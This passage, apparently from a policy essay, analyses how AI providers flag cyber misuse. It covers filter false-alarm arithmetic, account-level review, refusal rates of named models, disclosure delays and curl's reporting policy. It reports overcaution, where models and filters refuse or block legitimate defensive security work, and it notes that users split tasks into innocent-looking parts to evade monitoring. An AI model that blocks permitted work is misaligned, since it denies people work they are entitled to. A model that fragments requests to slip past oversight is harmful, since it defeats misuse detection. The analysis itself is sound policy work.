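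The study also found that the odds of a report being valid were a little over twice as high when AI had helped to reproduce the bug, but it found no link between validity and using AI to help write the report. This fits the experience at curl, where a demonstration was better evidence than a fluent explanation. The study covers all kinds of bugs, not just security flaws, and can detect AI use only if the discussion reveals it. Language models did most of the sorting, and people checked cases where two models disagreed.

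A government told that a model has found thousands of serious flaws should therefore expect many to be real bugs but perhaps only half to be as serious as the model rated them, which would still leave a great many serious flaws.

### One answer, a session or an account

An output that is harmless alone may be worrying when combined with others. American classification rules have dealt with this problem for decades. Under Executive Order 13526, officials can classify a collection of individually unclassified items if it reveals a connection that the separate items don't, and that connection meets the usual standard for classification.

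Suppose one public document shows which substation supplies a naval base, a second names the controller in that substation, and a third describes a flaw in the controller that will never be patched. Each document alone is of little interest to most readers, but together they show how to cut the power to the base.

The order covers only government information, so it wouldn't apply to most model answers, but its two conditions are a good test for them. An analyst who only counted cyber-related answers would worry more about a thousand answers on ordinary Python errors than about three on the substation, even though only the three reveal a new connection.

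An official who classifies a collection of information can see every item in it, but an AI provider often can't see all the related outputs. It has to choose whether to examine single answers, sessions, accounts or groups of accounts, and people who want to avoid attention can split a task into parts that look innocent. Examining larger units reveals more of the task, but the provider then has to keep more of its customers' data for longer, which law firms and hospitals may refuse to accept.

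Larger units can also mislead. If 400 people at a security company share an account, its records may look like one enormous attack.

Sometimes a worrying pattern appears only across many users. For example, 50 unconnected people might ask about the same obscure water-pump controller in one week, after years in which nobody did. Each might be a student or an engineer, and blocking them would achieve little. But the sudden interest might mean that news of a flaw is spreading, which the manufacturer would want to know. The AI provider may be the only organisation able to notice the pattern.

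### Why most flags would be wrong

Real national security concerns are presumably very rare among the requests AI companies receive, so they are hard to detect even with a very good filter. The numbers in the next few paragraphs are invented.

Suppose a provider receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are of real concern. Its filter catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It will flag 95 requests correctly and about 100,000 incorrectly, so about 1 flag in 1,000 is right. If a reviewer spends five minutes on each flag, checking them all takes more than 8,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work for four people.

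The false-alarm rate matters much more here than the share of dangerous requests caught, because only five dangerous requests are left to catch.

| Harmless requests wrongly flagged | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | About 100,000 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 95 | About 10,000 | About 1 in 100 |
| 0.01% | 95 | About 1,000 | About 1 in 12 |
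| 0.001% | 95 | About 100 | About 1 in 2 |

For half of its flags to be right, the filter can wrongly flag only about one in 100,000 harmless requests. That accuracy is hard to achieve when two experts reading the same text might disagree about whether it is harmless.

Looking at accounts instead of single requests can help greatly. Suppose the 10 million requests come from 500,000 accounts, with 20 requests each, and all 100 dangerous ones come from just five accounts. The provider reviews only accounts with at least five flags. The five dangerous accounts would average 19 flags each, so the provider would almost certainly find them all. A harmless account would have about a one-in-a-million chance of reaching five flags, so there would probably be at most one false alarm.

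This assumes that the filter's mistakes fall on people at random, but penetration testers ask about break-ins all day, so the filter will wrongly flag them more often than other users. If 1,000 of the accounts belong to security professionals and the filter flags half of what they ask, nearly all of them will reach five flags. The reviewers will then have to tell five attackers apart from about 1,000 professionals.

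Verified access is more useful here than it looks from a single request. If the provider has already checked 900 of those professionals, and none of the attackers is among them, reviewers have only about 105 accounts left to examine. About one in twenty of those is a real concern, and a small team can manage the review.

How accurate a filter must be also depends on what the provider does with a flag. If a false alarm means that a programmer gets a slightly worse answer, a filter may be acceptable even if only one in 1,000 of its flags is correct. The same filter would be far too inaccurate to use for reporting people to an intelligence agency.

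### What the companies publish about errors

Anthropic and OpenAI have published several figures on how their cyber safeguards perform. The last four rows below come from OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) and show results from an internal test of advanced requests, such as linking several exploits or bypassing a login.

| Model and access | Requests in the test | Result |
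|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 with its new filter | The technique in Amazon's report | Blocked over 99% |
| Astra, standard | Attempts to trick it into helping with attacks | Refused 91.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | Advanced cyber requests | Completed 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | Advanced cyber requests | Completed 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | Advanced cyber requests | Completed 57.3% |
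| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | Advanced cyber requests | Completed 95.0% |

None of these is a false-alarm rate, the number that matters most in the invented example. To measure it, a company would have to sample ordinary harmless requests and report how many its filter blocked. Neither company appears to have done so for its cyber safeguards. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* said only that it expected the safeguards on an earlier model to affect a "very small portion of traffic". In the invented example, a portion as small as 1% produced 100,000 false alarms.

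The results for GPT-5.6 Sol show that verifying a person's identity may change very little. Daybreak Blue removes the separate filters around the model, but the model still refused almost all the advanced requests. The big increase in compliance came with models OpenAI trained to refuse less. But OpenAI designed the test around high-risk work, so it doesn't show how often the model refuses Blue users' requests in routine defence.

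Plenty of evidence shows that defenders get refused, though little of it is numerical. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards "can also block legitimate defensive work". Security researchers complained of persistent refusals from GPT-5.5-Cyber, even though only vetted users had access. According to OpenAI's help pages, approved users can still have requests blocked for being too ambiguous.

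Anthropic deliberately blocks some harmless requests, and it made this "safety margin" much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. It also blocks requests that could be for attack or defence, including requests to find vulnerabilities. The margin makes sense if the aim is to catch almost every harmful request, but it makes a block on Fable 5 weak evidence that the user meant harm, because Anthropic expected many of the people it blocked to be innocent.

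### After a flag

The first response to a flag is usually automatic. OpenAI may block the answer, send the request to a less capable model, or pass the case on for enforcement. Anthropic sends blocked Fable 5 requests to the weaker Opus 4.8 and tells the user. A false alarm then does much less harm, because a programmer with an innocent question still gets an answer.

People review fewer cases than automated systems do. OpenAI uses both, and considers the severity of the activity, any legal requirements and whether the user has done it before. A user who thinks a block was a mistake can appeal, but OpenAI tells people not to include exploit targets or other organisations' confidential data unless it specifically asks for them. This is sensible, because anyone who stole the appeals could use that information in an attack. However, the person handling the appeal may lack the facts needed to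 tell whether the work was legitimate.

The response depends on whether the problem is a software flaw or a user. A software vendor can fix a flaw but can do little about a suspicious user, whom the police can investigate. If an unknown user gets a model to find a zero-day in a hospital's software, the AI provider may have to tell both the vendor and the police, and they need different information.

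When one of Anthropic's own models finds a flaw, the company or an outside firm reproduces it, rates its severity again, checks whether a fix already exists, and writes to the maintainers. The usual deadline for publishing is 90 days. Under its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure*, Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator if the maintainers don't reply within 15 days, and to publish within seven days if there is credible evidence that someone is already exploiting the flaw.

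How outputs get reported to the government is less clear. After the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic promised to notify officials of "significant" ways around its safeguards and significant patterns of misuse, and to take part in the federal clearinghouse for vulnerabilities. It hasn't said publicly how it will decide what is significant. Officials may miss an attack if it reports too little, but they will receive the 100,000 false alarms if it reports everything its filters catch.

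### Who is able to decide

No single organisation has all the facts. For the hospital exploit, they might be spread out like this:

- the AI provider knows which account asked for the exploit and what else it asked
- the software's maintainers know whether an attacker could reach the faulty code
- the hospital knows whether it has installed the patch
- an intelligence agency may know that a foreign group is trying to break into hospitals.

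When maintainers disagree with Anthropic about how severe a flaw is, Anthropic generally accepts their view. That is reasonable for questions about the code, which curl's experience suggests maintainers judge much better than the model does. But maintainers of free software often don't know who uses it, so they might rate a flaw as minor when an electricity company depends on the affected feature.

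A fair division of the work would have maintainers answer technical questions, and operators and the government answer questions about consequences. Someone would still have to combine their answers, which takes time from people who have little to spare. By May 2026, several maintainers had told Anthropic that they were severely overstretched, and some had asked it to report flaws more slowly.

### What delay costs

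By 22 May, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 high or critical flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. It had confirmed another 827 but not yet reported them. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. Some of the gap reflects how early the count was taken, but Garrity found in September that only 10.5% of Anthropic's 26,153 findings had reached its public record of disclosures. Human checking was the slowest step.

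While a flaw goes unreported, other people can find it too. Garrity counted 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. A criminal who found one of the other flaws first would not have announced it.

Skipping the checks doesn't solve the problem, because it moves the work to the maintainers. Some maintainers have asked for unchecked reports anyway, and Anthropic had sent 1,129 of them by May. For a small project, a batch of 45 long reports about trivial problems could hide the one report that needs attention that day.

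Maintainers can move fast when they recognise a serious report. *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that in October, curl brought a release forward by a few weeks because of one report of a significant flaw. The new version also fixed 21 less serious vulnerabilities. The main harm of false alarms may therefore be that they take time away from reports like that one.

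### When reporting spreads the finding

Checking a dangerous finding means showing it to more people, and the findings that most need a second opinion are also the ones that would do the most harm if they leaked. A provider's reviewer might share an exploit with an outside firm, the vendor, a coordinator and several government offices. If each person who learned of it had a 1% chance of leaking it, deliberately or not, the chance of a leak would be about 10% with ten people and about 39% with fifty.

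Whenever curl announces new vulnerabilities and their fixes, attackers can use AI to look for similar mistakes or for gaps in the fixes. Stenberg says many researchers do this immediately.

Since 26 October 2026, curl has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, before any fix exists, and to report only high and critical ones privately. The maintainers were close to exhaustion, and a public process lets other people help them judge and repair the flaws. Stenberg admits that this gives attackers slightly more time to exploit the flaws, but he could find no way to avoid it. Over 90% of recent submissions quickly proved to be below high severity, so the change removes most of the private work.

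Under this policy, someone has to judge a flaw's severity before deciding whether to keep it secret, and a mistake can't be undone. Stenberg thinks the danger is small because people who report flaws almost never understate them. His argument is convincing if curl is considered in isolation, but attackers can combine a minor flaw in curl with a flaw in another program, which the curl team may have no way of knowing about.
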